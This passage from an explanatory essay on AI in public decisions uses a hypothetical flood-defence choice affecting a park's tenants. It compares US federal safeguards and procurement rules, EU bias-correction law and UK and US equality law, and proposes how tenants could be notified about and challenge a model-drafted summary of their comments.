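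The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in certain fields, including emergency services and the design of public infrastructure that would endanger people if it failed. If a federal agency were choosing the floodwall, a model that recommended Plan A would probably qualify, even if a person made the final choice, but a model that only summarised comments might not. OMB recognised that AI creates risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, but it didn't extend the safeguards to those uses.

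Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. They must test high-impact AI before using it and assess its impact, including any unlawful discrimination. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Affected people must get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". OMB also tells agencies to invite public feedback where appropriate, and suggests public hearings as one way to do it. Such feedback could suit a collective decision better than an appeal.

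Agencies can avoid some of these duties. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The same officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, though the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. The tenants could not sue to enforce the memorandum, because OMB states that it creates no rights for the public. They would have to rely on another law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside an agency's arbitrary decisions.

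The memorandum does not bind states or local bodies, which make many decisions about floods. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) reports that only a few states have a process for deciding on certain uses of AI. It cites a 2024 survey in which 59% of state and local employees said their agency had already made an AI application available. The federation wants officials to ask first whether to use AI at all, which is easy to skip once staff already have the software.

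Separate rules cover the models that federal agencies buy. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, OMB issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts.

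### Whether an adjustment for equity removes bias or adds it

The authority might learn that its model recommends protection for fewer renters than owners, and ask the supplier to adjust it. EU lawmakers and the Trump administration approach such requests with nearly opposite concerns.

In its July amendments, the European Union treated finding and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, because biased tools can shut some groups out of public services. It was especially concerned about systems whose outputs affect their own future data. For instance, if a model assigns fewer inspectors to a park, they will record fewer faults there, and the model will then assign even fewer. On this view, leaving the model uncorrected preserves an existing distortion.

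The executive order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that makes models less accurate. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. On this view, a developer who adjusts outputs towards a preferred pattern replaces facts with politics and hides the choice from users. The objection has merit even for someone who wants to help the tenants. If a supplier made its model recommend protection equally often for renters and owners, the advice could obscure the fact that this valley's renters live in weaker homes on lower ground.

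Much of the disagreement comes from using "adjustment" for both factual corrections and value judgements. Allowing for the pumps that kept the park's recorded damage low makes an estimate more accurate, and both sides should welcome that. Multiplying the park's losses by 1.69 is a value judgement, but so is a weight of 1, so leaving the number out doesn't make a model neutral. The executive order seems to allow the board's weight, since an official who types it into the prompt has openly asked for that judgement.

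EU law lets organisations use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. They must show that other data, including invented data, would not work, and must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The amendments did not require users of AI to look for bias. The river authority could usually start with a paired test on invented cases, which does not require anyone's medical records. Whether it may then treat one group better depends on equality law, which allows some measures to offset disadvantage.

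UK law requires public bodies to consider how to reduce disadvantages linked to protected characteristics. It lets them treat disabled people more favourably than others, but sets tighter limits on favouring people because of their race or sex. Income is not a protected characteristic, and the Treasury's manual provides for equity weights based on it.

In the United States, courts apply their strictest constitutional test when government treats people differently by race, and a much looser one when it does so by income. Giving more weight to poorer households or limiting each person's chance of drowning is therefore much easier to defend in court than setting a racial target. Federal agencies still have to look for unlawful discrimination in high-impact AI, so the purchasing rules don't exempt them from testing how a model treats different groups.

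### What the park's residents should get

In any of the three systems, the river authority could probably have a model summarise the comments without telling the tenants. It should tell them anyway, by post and in the languages they use, at least two weeks before the vote:

"We used a language model to sort your comments on the flood plans and to draft the summary for the board. We enclose the part of the draft about the park, with the comments it is based on. If anything is wrong or missing, you can phone Ms Reed by 14 May. She can stop the summary from going to the board. A housing adviser who does not work for us will help you free of charge. We will not give your name to the park's owner."

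The tenants should be able to raise different objections with different people:

| Objection | Who answers it | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| "Only three of us want to move." | Reviewer | The sentence, before the board sees it |
| "You left out the road." | Reviewer, then the named official | The summary, or written reasons for releasing it unchanged |
| "The model treats renters worse." | Independent auditor | The authority repeats the paired test and may stop using the model |
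| "A weight of 1.69 is too low." | The board, at a public meeting | The standard, or a written reply |
| "The board ignored what we wrote." | A court | The decision, which the board may have to take again |

Any tenant should be able to complain on behalf of the whole park, and whoever handles the complaint should search all 500 comments for the same fault. The adviser should accept objections by phone and write them down, since the night worker may have only a ten-minute break and no computer.

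If the board votes for Plan A, its decision letter should answer the park's objections and give the last date for going to court.
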